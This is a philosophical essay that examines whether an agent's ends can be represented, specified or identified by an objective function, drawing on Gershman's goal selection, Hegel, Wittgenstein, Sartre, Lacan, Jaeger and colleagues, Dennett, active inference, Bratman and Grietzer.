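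δₜ = R_g(sₜ) + γV̂_g(sₜ₊₁) − V̂_g(sₜ)

This is positive when things go better than the agent expected. At the upper level the agent chooses which goal to have, and what Gershman calls its *subjective function* measures how good each choice is. The one he studies is the expected sum of future prediction errors. Each new estimate appears once with a plus sign and again, at the following step, with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

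U_g = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V_g − V̂_g

The agent is therefore drawn to goals that will turn out better than it expects. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a pianist can play her scales 95% of the time and has a 2% chance of getting through a difficult concerto. She knows both figures, so both goals score 0. She thinks she has a 30% chance of learning a certain sonata, but her real chance is 60%, so the sonata scores 0.3 and she takes it up. Once her estimate has risen to 60%, the sonata scores 0 and she looks for another goal. In a fuller version of the model, which uses αV_g + (1 − α)U_g, goals she has mastered keep some of their appeal.

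Gershman uses the rule to explain a range of findings:

- Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people. In a gambling experiment, people's reported well-being followed their recent prediction errors.
- People often prefer wages that rise over time, even when the total is lower.
- Young children who were told to fetch a pencil from a wall usually took one within easy reach. Children who were invited to make a game of it tended to choose pencils they had to jump for.

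The rule also plausibly explains games like Twister, where a player has to switch from one objective to another and back. Some of its explanations are weaker. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid being tested, whereas pigeons give up food for lights that signal early whether food is coming. Gershman explains this difference by supposing that the people are too optimistic and the pigeons too pessimistic. Both assumptions have some support, but with a free choice between them the rule could explain almost any attitude to information. The pianist example also raises a puzzle, because if she can foresee that the sonata will go better than she expects, she should already expect more of it. Gershman deals with this by assuming that her estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while she chooses.

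### One level up

A fixed rule selects the pianist's goals, which change from month to month. Gershman accepts that his two levels can be rewritten as one by treating the agent's current goal and its estimates as part of its state. He keeps them separate because an agent can plan more easily once it has settled on a goal, and because people tend to persevere with goals they have chosen. But since the rewriting is always possible, an agent of this kind has a single fixed objective, which somebody could write down before the agent did anything. Changing goals are therefore not enough to refute the representation claim, or even the specification claim.

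The identity claim does not follow. When the pianist practises, she is trying to play the sonata. Discovering that she was unexpectedly good at chess might surprise her just as much, but it would not give her what she was after. A rule can select a person's ends without being one of them. People like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they do not eat it in order to reproduce. A program that calculated the expected error of every goal and picked the goal with the highest would come closer to having what the rule measures as its end, but Gershman's evidence does not show that people do this.

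A sceptic may now ask where the rule comes from. If an agent needs a higher objective to select its objectives, it seems to need a still higher one to select that, and so on. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) try to stop this regress in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They define goals much as Bowling and colleagues do, and they let the goal determine which differences the agent notices. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes as the same, but if she also wants coffee, she must separate those that pass the café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues suggest that agents select goals by how usefully they divide up experience. Early in a game of chess, "control the centre" helps a player choose between moves, whereas "checkmate the king" does not. Their formal test is whether the agent can get from its present behaviour into every resulting category by small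 enough changes. They think this ability is desirable whatever the agent's goals are, and so needs no further preference to justify it.

An agent that wants nothing passes the test perfectly. Because everything is equally good to it, it has only one category and is already in it. To exclude such an agent, Amir and colleagues balance ease of control against how finely a goal divides up experience. But the balance needs a weight, and asking where that weight comes from raises the original question again.

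A formaliser, meaning someone who thinks that a function can capture an agent's ends, can stop the regress more simply by denying that an agent must have selected its highest rule. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) observes that even AI systems that modify their own reward models do so within a framework that people designed, and contrasts this with the way people change their desires. But people did not choose the dispositions with which they began to revise their desires either. A rule can govern what an agent does even if the agent did not adopt it for a reason, so the regress does not refute the formaliser's position.

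It also doesn't prove the formaliser right. A theorist can always say afterwards that the agent was following a higher rule, "adopt whichever ends this agent adopts", but that rule is as empty as the function that represented a stone. A higher rule is useful only if someone can state it in advance and it could turn out to be false. Gershman's rule meets this standard fairly well. It predicts that the pianist will lose interest in a piece she plays exactly as well as she expects to, so a woman who plays the same nocturne every evening for forty years is evidence against it, unless the theorist raises α to fit her behaviour.

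But it selects goals from a list of states that the agent can already represent. Before he bought his subscription, Bill had no list that included what he now hears in Brahms, and the physician's list changed when he gave up the idea of vital force. A rule that covered both cases would have to specify how the list grows, and de Blanc's corridor shows how much has to be decided even when only one cell is added. A sceptic who thinks that a person can step back from any end will also doubt that there is a highest rule, since a person could step back from that too.

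## Whether the will is an object that can be described at all

Someone who looks for the rule by which a person's ends change assumes that the person's will has a content that an observer with enough information could write down. Some philosophers reject this assumption. In their view, the will is not another thing in a person alongside her beliefs, desires and habits, so even a complete list of what she wants would not describe it. Hegel, Wittgenstein and Sartre each defended a version of this view for different reasons, though none of them wrote about objective functions. More recently, a group of researchers in biology, philosophy and cognitive science has argued that agency is not computation.

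### Hegel on giving up any end

In *Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, a translation of his 1821 handbook, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel starts from two abilities that he thinks people can find in themselves. The first is the ability to disregard any desire, role or plan. Hegel thinks only human beings can commit suicide, because only they can give up everything, even life. He also describes how the French revolutionaries abolished institutions they had set up themselves, because any definite institution seemed to them to violate equality. The second is the ability to settle on something. A person who used only the first ability would will nothing, and so would not be exercising a will. Hegel quotes Goethe's remark that anyone who wants to be great must be able to limit himself.

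He then argues that willing unites these two abilities. In friendship, for example, a man willingly limits himself for someone else's sake and still feels that he is himself. In outline, the argument is:

1. Whatever end a person has, she can give it up.
2. If she gave up every end and adopted none, she would not be willing anything.
3. Willing therefore consists in settling on a definite end while remaining able to give it up.
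4. A list of ends, however long, contains only what she has settled on.
5. So no list of ends is her will.

A critic can answer that withdrawing is one more thing a person can want. A monk who renounces property, family and career has renunciation as his end, and a theorist can rank it first among the monk's ends. Hegel makes half of this objection himself when he points out that having no definite character is itself a definite character.

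But the monk can also give up renunciation and leave the monastery. Adding "staying free to leave" to the theorist's list doesn't help, because the monk could give that up too. Hegel is describing how the monk stands towards every item on the list, and no further item could capture that. The point is sound but modest, since a defender of objective functions has already conceded that the function is only half of the model and that commitment belongs to the agent who acts on it. The representation claim still holds, because a function can rank a woman's options correctly on Monday even if she is free to change her mind on Tuesday. The specification claim is less secure, because a function written on Monday may misrepresent her on Tuesday unless she gives up ends according to some rule. Hegel's argument does not show that no such rule exists.

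Hegel's remarks on impulses bear more directly on objective functions. Suppose a man is hungry, tired and eager to finish a letter. Hegel argues that each impulse only pushes towards its own satisfaction and contains no measure of how far it should give way to the others. The man's hunger doesn't determine how much sleep a meal is worth, or even whether he should have soup or bread, since every impulse has many possible objects. He has to rank his impulses himself. He could adopt a rule, such as following whichever impulse will bring more satisfaction, but Meyer (2024), in *Hegel on Free Will*, points out that choosing this rule over another is again a bare decision. He can't appeal to his overall happiness either, because according to Hegel, what counts as happiness depends on each person's own feelings, which leads back to the impulses that happiness was supposed to put in order.

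A decision theorist can reply that it does not matter where a ranking came from, since the utility theorem requires only that the man have one. This protects the representation claim. The identity claim is harder to defend, because the man could not have decided how to rank his impulses by consulting the ranking that this decision produced. If the theorist explains the decision with a further function, she faces the regress of higher-order objectives.

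Hegel thought that a truly free will has a fixed content of its own, and he set out to describe it as a system that includes property, morality, the family and the state. Meyer suggests that this content consists of rules that people make for themselves and that hold across many people, times and situations. He contrasts choosing a flavour of ice cream with choosing a principle by which to decide. Such rules are easier to write down than desires, so on Meyer's reading Hegel offers doubtful support to opponents of the specification claim. However, Hegel warned readers not to expect a law-book from his system, partly because applying general concepts to particular cases ends in decisions that philosophy does not supply.

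Scholars disagree about how much of the agent remains once the will is distinguished from all of its contents. Roy's *In seinem Anderen bei sich selbst zu sein* (2006) criticises two extremes. Allen Wood holds that a person is free in relation to an object when it belongs to her rational project, which a theorist could model fairly easily. Slavoj Žižek, who reads Hegel through the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, reduces the free act to an empty symbolic gesture, and Roy objects that this leaves nothing of Hegel's subject. Hegel insists that a will must settle on something definite, which counts against Žižek's account, but also that it can give up whatever it settles on, which Wood's account seems to understate.

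### Wittgenstein on raising an arm

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed willing in the first part of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in remarks reprinted on the Will Project's *Ludwig Wittgenstein’s Concept of the Will*. The best known of them starts from the fact that when I raise my arm, my arm goes up. It then asks what is left over if I take away my arm's going up from my raising it. The question seems to call for an inner act of will. But *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) attributes it to an imagined speaker whose confusion Wittgenstein rejects, and Candlish, in *Das Wollen ist auch nur eine Erfahrung*, complains that writers usually discuss it out of context. The surrounding remarks contain a dilemma, which Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, reconstructs. With its consequence for describing the will added, it is:

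1. If willing were an inner event that turned a movement into an action, it would be either something a person does or something that happens to her.
2. If she does it, a further act of willing has to make it voluntary, and another has to make that one voluntary, without end.
3. If it only happens to her, then her raising her arm begins with something outside her control and is no longer her doing.
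4. So willing is not an inner event, and nothing of that kind remains when we take away the arm's movement.
5. A complete description of her inner events would therefore contain no item that is her will.

Wittgenstein also argues against other candidates. Wishing cannot be what remains, because someone who wished for her arm to rise and then saw it go up would be surprised, whereas nobody is surprised by her own voluntary movements. The feeling of movement cannot be what remains either, because a man in a laboratory, with his eyes shut and under an electric current, may report that he is moving his arm when it is still. Schroeder adds that people don't raise their arms by doing something else first. They don't contract certain muscles in order to raise an arm, since most of them don't know which muscles those are. In ordinary conversation, people also speak voluntarily without any inner preliminaries.

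The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a way out of the dilemma in the 1960s. Suppose a diner raises her arm because she wants to get the waiter's attention and believes that this will do it. On Davidson's view, her movement is an action because this desire and this belief caused it. She need not have willed the desire, so there is no regress, and she is still in control because the causes are her own attitudes. What remains after the subtraction is the desire and the belief. This suits a defender of objective functions, because a utility function seems to describe the desire, and a set of probabilities the belief.

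But the same causes can be present without the action, as in Chisholm's example of a nephew who accidentally runs over the uncle he wants to kill. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. Davidson admitted he could not spell out the right way for attitudes to cause actions. His answer to the regress still works, since an event can cause an action without being voluntary itself. But he has not shown how to identify willing with its causes.

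Wittgenstein's argument therefore counts against the identity claim only in its realist form, which says that utility is a quantity inside the agent that she tries to increase. Constructivists never thought utility named an inner event. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, don't need it to name one either. Schroeder doubts that our concepts work as functionalists need them to. A man who badly wants strawberries and learns that there are some in the fridge will probably eat them, but he may save them, offer them to a neighbour or remember an urgent phone call. His desire and belief make eating them understandable without guaranteeing that he will. A theorist can add the neighbour and the phone call to the model and predict probabilities instead of certainties. Schroeder's point is about what "desire" means, so it does not rule out such a model, and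 the representation and specification claims remain tenable.

In *Grammars of the Will*, Hertzberg argues that a person's will is partly something that other people are prepared to respect, which a search inside the agent would miss. When a stranger on a train asks to have your newspaper after you, his request changes your situation even if you ignore it, because whatever you do now counts as obliging him or not. Suppose a dying father asks his daughter to give a large sum to his nurse. If the daughter comes to believe that the nurse manipulated him, she may no longer feel bound by the request. A father who made the same decision freely could rank outcomes the same way, so a function that recorded only the ranking could not show which father's request expressed his own will. A theorist could add the history of each man's preferences, but would then need a standard for telling influence from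 manipulation.

### Sartre and Lacan on the agent as a lack

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise. He is playing at being a waiter. Unlike an inkwell, which just is an inkwell, he has to keep making himself a waiter. He gets up at five every morning, though he could always stay in bed and lose his job. Sartre thinks moods work the same way. A sad man lifts his head and becomes lively when a stranger arrives, then returns to his sadness when the stranger leaves.

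Sartre concludes that a conscious being never fully coincides with what it is. He compares such a being to a crescent moon, which lacks the part that would make it full. The waiter would like to be a waiter as solidly as the inkwell is an inkwell, while remaining conscious and free. Sartre thinks this combination is impossible, and that people call it God when they imagine it as a being beyond the world.

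Jacques Lacan held a related view, which, according to Kingston University's *Desire*, distinguished desire from need and demand. A baby needs milk, which only another person can provide, and soon demands that person's love as well. Desire begins in the gap between need and demand, as a desire to be what the other person desires, and nothing the baby receives can satisfy it. Lacan called it "a relation of being to lack". People usually explain the missing object with a fantasy, for instance that someone stole it. Psychoanalysis is meant to help them recognise that they never had it.

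Their views differ, but they support a common argument:

1. A conscious agent is never identical with any role or aim, since she has to keep taking it up.
2. What she ultimately wants is something that would end this condition, such as being complete and conscious at once, or having an object that left nothing to desire.
3. No such thing is possible.
4. So no outcome she could attain is what she ultimately wants.
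5. A function that ranks attainable outcomes therefore leaves out her ultimate end.

Insatiable desire is fairly easy to formalise. Suppose a stamp collector with n stamps always wants n + 1. However many he buys, he will be one short. A function that rises with every stamp ranks his options correctly and has no maximum as long as there are more stamps to buy. Lacan himself wrote formulas for desire and fantasy, and in a seminar of 1972–73 he described mathematical formalisation as his goal.

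Unlike the waiter, the collector knows what he lacks. One more stamp would briefly close the gap, but no promotion would make the waiter coincide with himself. Sartre adds that people do not normally have this supreme value in mind as an object. Lacan held that desire is unconscious and that speech can never fully state it. Some of his colleagues thought that logic alone could not capture it either. Serge Leclaire argued that desire also depends on the body, and André Green argued that questions about feeling do not have purely formal answers.

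This reply protects the argument but leaves the representation claim intact. If the missing object is impossible, it is not among the agent's options and cannot affect how she ranks them. Nor does it seem to be an end that she wills, since people cannot take the means to something impossible that they are unaware of. At most, it explains why people feel disappointed after they get what they wanted. The second premise is also doubtful as a claim about everybody, since a thirsty woman who drinks a glass of water has usually got what she was after.

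The waiter's freedom to stay in bed is much better evidence against the identity claim, because his aims do not follow from what he is the way an inkwell's uses follow from its shape. Lacan's account raises a separate doubt about the specification claim. If he is right, no agent could write down her own objective function by consulting her desires, though an observer might still infer one from her conduct.

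### Living agents and relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that algorithms cannot fully capture agency. They distinguish a "small world", such as a game with defined pieces and moves, from the "large world" in which organisms live. There, an unlimited number of things might matter, and the things that do matter share no common property. For example, water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to drill its way through, while a porpoise glides through water but has to deal with currents. Each has to pick out the features that matter to it before it can solve any problem.

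Their main argument has five steps:

1. An agent in a large world has to pick out what is relevant before it can reason about what to do.
2. An algorithm works only within a set of features and operations that someone has already defined.
3. To pick out the relevant features by an algorithm, the agent would need a wider set from which to pick them, then a way of defining that set, and so on without end.
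4. Living agents do pick out what is relevant.
5. So they do not do it by an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb do not solve the problem, because an agent must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a suitable rule.

Jaeger and colleagues add a biological explanation of where relevance comes from. Enzymes drive the chemical reactions in a cell, but the cell has to keep replacing them with the help of the enzymes it already has. It also maintains the membrane and the internal conditions in which they work. The working parts therefore depend on one another for their existence. The biologist Robert Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", meaning that everything that makes a part of the system is itself made inside the system. He argued that no algorithmic model could capture it completely. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that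 some things are good or bad for an organism because it must keep rebuilding itself or die, whereas a program has nothing at stake and can only pursue a target that someone else has set.

They accept that a program can imitate parts of this process, but they claim it will always leave something out. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

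Defenders of computation have several replies. One is that the regress argument, if it worked, would also apply to organisms, which evidently stop the regress somehow. Jaeger and colleagues explain how a bacterium does this. It swims towards sugar by adjusting how often its flagella change their motion, and it doesn't have to work out that sugar is relevant because it inherited this response from ancestors that survived. But an inherited response looks very much like a fixed rule, which a program could also have.

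Rosen's proof is also in dispute. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that its central step fails. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a standard notation for computable functions. Circularity alone does not prevent computation, since programmers routinely write programs that print their own code. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the parts of a cell build one another, whereas the parts of a program only exchange information. This is a real difference between cells and most programs, but it concerns what they are made of and how they persist, and does not rule out a program that could calculate what a cell will do.

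The comparison with Gödel is weaker still, because a process can follow an algorithm even if no theory proves every truth about it. For example, no reliable set of axioms settles, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet each program is an algorithm.

Machines also no longer need someone to tell them what is relevant in each task. Language models can now work in large, unfamiliar programs, where they have to find which of thousands of files are relevant to a bug. Jaeger and colleagues could point out that engineers still set such a model's input symbols and training objective in advance. But a fixed alphabet doesn't limit what a writer can write about, and people can work out what is relevant even though evolution fixed the receptors in their eyes.

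The best reply from Jaeger and colleagues is that a simulation of an organism is not an organism. They accuse computationalists of mistaking the map for the territory, and many computationalists do claim that the brain is literally a computer. But an objective function is only supposed to describe an agent, and a description could be complete without having anything at stake itself. Jaeger and colleagues still need Rosen's disputed result to show that every such description leaves something out.

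If Jaeger and colleagues are right, the specification claim is false of living agents, because nobody could list in advance what might come to matter to them. The representation claim would be in less danger, because the utility theorem proves that a function exists without proving that any computer could calculate it. But the theorem requires a definite set of outcomes, and Jaeger and colleagues deny that the features that might matter form such a set. A theorist could try to avoid this problem by using every physically possible history of the world, but nobody could write down the resulting function. The identity claim would also fail for an organism whose goals arise from keeping itself going, if those goals change with its circumstances. Refuting Jaeger and colleagues would not establish any of the three claims, however, since an algorithm need not maximise anything.

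Their claim that staying alive is the first and most fundamental goal of every organism also fits badly with Hegel's account of the will. A hunger striker recognises what would keep her alive and refuses it, a kind of withdrawal that Hegel thought only human beings could manage. Self-maintenance may explain why anything matters to a bacterium, but it does not determine what the hunger striker wills.

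### From "not an object" to "not formalisable"

Suppose Hegel, Wittgenstein and Sartre are right that the will is not one more item with a content. It does not follow that nobody can formalise an agent's ends. The squaring function is not 4, 9, 16 or any other square, and no list of squares is the function, yet x² specifies it completely. In the same way, a theorist could agree that a person's will is none of her ends and try to specify how she comes to have them. If E is her present set of ends and h is her history so far, the theorist needs a procedure f such that

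f(h, E) = E′,

where E′ is the set of ends she has next. For the monk, E might contain renunciation and E′ might contain marriage. The procedure is not an end that he could give up, any more than squaring is a number. Olson's logic already treats willing as an operator on sentences and not as the name of a thing.

Wittgenstein's distinction between capacities and processes does not rule out describing the will, because whether someone can specify a capacity depends on which capacity it is. Schroeder explains that understanding chess is a capacity and not something that goes on in the mind, since nobody runs through all the rules when she decides to play. Yet the rules for legal moves fit on a few pages. Recognising a good joke is also a capacity, but nobody has managed to write it down.

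Hegel would object to treating the will as a capacity at all, because he thinks this separates the will from what it wills, as if it were a tool applied to material from elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of a procedure that only selects from given desires. But a procedure can also produce things that were not among its inputs, as a program that writes proofs does, so f could in principle generate the kind of rules that Meyer takes to be the content of a free will. Writing down f for a real person would be enormously difficult, and f must also make predictions that could fail, because otherwise it is as empty as the function that represented a stone.

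Another objection is that even a perfect procedure describes the agent from outside and leaves out the standpoint of the one deciding. Wittgenstein compares a gymnastics pupil who gives himself orders and carries them out with a chemist who predicts how metals will react to acids. Both might say what is about to happen, but they learned to do so in very different ways. Suppose Ana tells her editor that she will finish a chapter on Friday. The editor, who has a very good model of Ana, predicts the same thing. By Thursday, Ana is far behind. The editor should change her prediction, but Ana can keep to her decision by working faster. If Ana only revised her estimate, she would be treating her own action as something to predict, as the chemist does, rather than something to decide.

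Ana also could not use the model to avoid deciding. If it predicted that she would finish, she would still have to sit down and write, and the prediction might reassure her so much that she stopped. In 1960, the physicist Donald MacKay argued that a person is not bound to accept a forecast of her own free choice, even if everyone else would be right to believe it, because believing it would change the state on which it was based. Korsgaard's account of commitment leads to a similar conclusion, because a forecast that turns out false is not a commitment that Ana has failed to honour.

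These are good reasons to distinguish deciding from predicting, but they do not show that a decision has no formal description. Consider a program that reads a forecast of its next output, either 0 or 1, and prints the other digit. Any forecast it reads will be wrong. Yet its code describes it completely, and anyone who knows which forecast it has read can predict what it will print. An agent can therefore be fully specified even if there are limits on what we can usefully tell it about its own next move.

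A defender of the practical standpoint may reply that the program decides nothing, whereas Ana has to decide what to do, and no set of facts about her can settle that for her. That seems right, and it counts against the identity claim, because a model can correctly describe Ana as maximising a function even if that description is not what she commits herself to when she decides. It does not count against the specification claim, because the editor could have a complete model of Ana while she still had a chapter to write. To show that no such model is possible, a sceptic needs the further premise that no procedure could produce Ana's ends. Hegel, Wittgenstein and Sartre do not establish this premise. Jaeger and colleagues argue for it, but their argument depends on a regress that organisms somehow escape and on Rosen's disputed proof.

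## Rival accounts of agency and what each would have to specify

Defenders of the objective function dealt with cases such as the hopeful resident and the doctor who steps aside by placing commitment outside the function, in the rest of the agent. A complete description of the agent would have to cover the rest too, and philosophers and scientists disagree about what it consists of.

### Beliefs, desires and the missing agent

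Most philosophers of action start from beliefs and desires, as Davidson did when he explained why a diner raises her arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard theory. It holds that an agent is anything whose mental states can make sense of its movements and cause them in the right way. The theory also covers things people do by accident. A woman who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has performed both actions, because she turned on the light intentionally.

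A full specification of an agent on Davidson's account would list its beliefs, its confidence in each, its desires and their strengths. It would also need to include how these beliefs and desires produce movement, which Davidson could not spell out.

In a 1992 paper, the philosopher David Velleman objected that this account leaves out the agent. An addict may inject heroin while knowing that she would do better to resist. A man who insults a friend may say afterwards that it was his resentment speaking. In both cases a desire and a belief cause the behaviour, as the theory requires, but the person hardly seems to take part. Harry Frankfurt had suggested in 1971 that people identify with a desire by wanting to have it and wanting it to move them. But a person can disown this higher-order desire too. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that nobody can disown, and proposed the desire to act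 in accordance with reasons. Anyone who asks whether to disown it is looking for a reason, and so still relies on it.

Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. On his view, the agent is the human being who acts, and the addict takes part in her action, though in a defective way. Jennifer Hornsby rejects the standard theory altogether. In *Agency and Alienation*, she imagines Jane, who receives a detailed account of the nerve impulses behind a man's arm movement, with no mention of the man. Jane can work out how the arm comes to move, but she will not find anyone moving it. On Hornsby's alternative, someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it rises because she tries. Hornsby accepts that this account is circular.

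Mele's reply suits anyone who wants to specify an agent formally, because it treats the whole system as the agent and so doesn't require finding a part that plays that role. Hornsby's definition is harder to use, since a designer would already have to know what it is to raise an arm at will. But Velleman's cases remain a problem. A reluctant addict and a contented one may take the same doses and make the same sacrifices for them, so the same utility function fits both. To distinguish them, a specification must also record each addict's attitude towards her own desires.

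### Whatever is best predicted as an agent

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) makes agency depend on prediction. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, this predictive success justifies attributing beliefs and desires to the machine. He rejected describing a lectern as wanting above all to stay where it is, because that description predicts nothing people did not already know. Philosophers who are realists about the mind think an agent must also have internal states with the right content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

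A thermostat that seems to want a warm room fails a simple test described in *Math for AI safety*. If somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it responds to a drop in temperature by making the room even colder, whereas a person who found the heater blowing cold air would turn it off.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this kind of test into a definition. They describe the world by variables, each with a mechanism, which is the rule by which it depends on other variables. Let c stand for the mechanisms of everything except the candidate agent, and let F(c) be the rule that the candidate follows in those surroundings. The candidate is an agent with utility function U if, for every c,

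F(c) maximises E[U | s, c] over all the rules s that it could follow.

In any environment, the candidate follows a rule that is best for U in that environment. The thermostat fails this test for a U that gives warm rooms high scores, because it follows the same rule whatever it is connected to.

But if U is constant, every rule maximises it equally well, so everything is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues admit this, and say that such a description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also follows different rules in at least two settings. This excludes the stone, which lies still everywhere, but not a machine that malfunctions differently in two factories, because every malfunction still maximises a constant U. The definition is informative only when somebody has chosen U in advance, which is also what made the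 utilities fitted to language models a real test.

This account must specify U, the range of settings and a standard of rationality. The woman who trains for a race but stays in bed one Tuesday is a hard case, since the definition requires the best response in every setting. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other standards of rationality. But a standard that permits her lapse must specify which departures from the best response count as lapses, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine this.

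The definition is better at locating an agent. In a common type of learning program, an "actor" chooses the actions that a "critic" predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards that follow. Neither part aims at the reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a simpler model with one reward-maximising agent correctly summarises the two-part model. This supports Mele, since the end belongs to the whole system rather than to either part.

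When an observer already knows what an agent wants, the agent's behaviour can reveal much about its beliefs. Suppose a doctor wants only to cure her patients. She thinks that one treatment cures 90% of people who have a certain gene and 20% of the rest, and that another cures 50% of everyone. If a patient has the gene with probability α, she should prefer the first treatment when 0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) is more than 0.5, that is, when α is above about 43%. An observer who sees where she switches gets one equation about her estimates, and can get more by changing other facts. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this method. If an agent does well enough under all such changes, its choices almost always determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that affect its utility. The theorem takes the utility function as given, so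 it does not help anyone find it.

### Ends as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes perception and action in the same terms. An agent has a model of the world and a *goal distribution* g, which gives each observation x a probability according to how much the agent would like to receive it. Its "surprise" at an observation is −log g(x), which is high when g(x) is low. *Math for AI safety* scores a policy π by

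F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ),

and the agent chooses a policy with a low score. The first sum is the surprise it expects. The second is the information it expects its observations x to give it about the hidden state of the world, z.

An end can be understood as a prediction that a creature acts to make true. Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives feeling warm a probability of 0.88 and feeling cold 0.12. The surprise is then about 0.13 for warmth and 2.12 for cold. If putting on a coat raises its chance of feeling warm from 10% to 90%, its expected surprise falls from 1.92 to 0.33, so it puts on the coat.

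The first sum is expected utility in a different notation. If we take log g(x) as the utility of an observation, warmth is worth 2 more than cold, and minimising surprise maximises expected utility. We can translate any bounded utility function over observations this way. The first sum therefore has the same limits as other functions that score observations one at a time and add up the scores. It cannot distinguish a woman in the experience machine from one who really writes a novel. The second sum is new because it makes learning valuable in itself, whereas an ordinary utility maximiser values information only when it might improve a later choice.

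A well-known objection is that an agent that disliked surprise would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. That would be true if the agent compared its observations with its own forecasts. Defenders reply that the goal distribution can give darkness a low probability, and that a dark room offers nothing to learn. This answers the objection, but it makes the word "prediction" misleading. Evidence that Ana will miss her deadline should change her forecast but need not change her end, so describing her requires one distribution that responds to evidence and another that does not. The second distribution only restates her end, and the theory does not explain where that end comes from.

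### Intentions that settle a question

Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), adds intentions to beliefs and desires. He imagines someone who can stop at either of two bookshops on the way home and finds them equally attractive. Her desires are only considerations for her to weigh, and they don't settle where she will go. Once she forms an intention to go to one shop, the question is settled, and she can plan her route, tell a friend where to meet her and stop thinking about the other shop. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, sums up the theory as an account of agents who need plans to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with other people.

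Plans are usually incomplete. If Ana intends to visit an archive in March, she still has to work out how to get there, and she turns down a wedding invitation for the same week. She does not reconsider the trip every morning. A full specification of a planning agent would therefore include its current plans as well as its beliefs and desires, and would require the plans to be consistent and to include the necessary means. It would also need a rule for when to reconsider, which is the hardest part to specify. Cohen and Levesque found that their first definition described a fanatic, an agent that gives up a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible.

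Bratman also answers Velleman by arguing that people have *self-governing policies* about which of their desires to treat as reasons. A man may have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. If he lashes out anyway, there is a good sense in which his action does not reflect where he stands. Bratman thinks such policies have the authority to settle where a person stands because they give that person's life coherence over time, and he accepts that people can re-examine them.

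This account distinguishes the reluctant addict from the contented one, provided that only the reluctant one has a policy against treating her craving as a reason. It works less well for a woman whose parents taught her to ignore her own comfort. She may follow that policy for thirty years and then decide that it was never hers, even though it organized her life. Ally doubts that plans and coordination explain what an intention is, and describes it as a commitment to bring about something the agent sees as good. Wallace's example of a man who sets out for rum at midnight against his better judgement counts against that view.

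### Doing mathematics mathematically

These accounts let someone state an end first and then ask how an agent pursues it. Peli Grietzer rejects this order in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026). The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. Grietzer argues that rational people have no final goals, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In Grietzer's view, people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices such as mathematics, friendship or art.

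Grietzer describes a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, in which doing well now reliably helps people do well later. His slogan for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a friend deepens a friendship by being a good friend.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's essay on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, including elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. He observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others, and suggests that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story. One of Tao's examples is Szemerédi's theorem. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences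 of every finite length. Mathematicians looking for new proofs developed tools in several fields, and Ben Green and Tao later used some of these ideas to show that the primes contain such sequences too.

A theorist could split Tao's account into a utility function over theorems and a set of beliefs about which theorems lead to others. Grietzer thinks this would be artificial, because part of what makes a piece of work good is how it builds on earlier work and prepares for later work. He extends this idea to how people reflect on their values. If freedom reliably brings comfort and health, Grietzer takes that as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, whereas someone looking for final ends takes it as a sign that freedom may be only a means to them. Similarly, people who defend quantum physics by mentioning its applications seldom mean that it has no other value.

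The account depends on what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition, which requires that, among the things a mathematician can do *as a mathematician*, the best work is also roughly the best for the future of mathematics. He admits rare exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics $100 billion on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the most useful mathematics Lurie could do would be long division. The condition otherwise holds mainly because it compares only mathematical actions. Drawing on a paper by Liam Kofi Bright, Grietzer argues that scientists who promoted the truth by any available means would resort to fraud, bribery and propaganda. If they can influence science only by submitting research to one another, the community has a chance to correct their mistakes.

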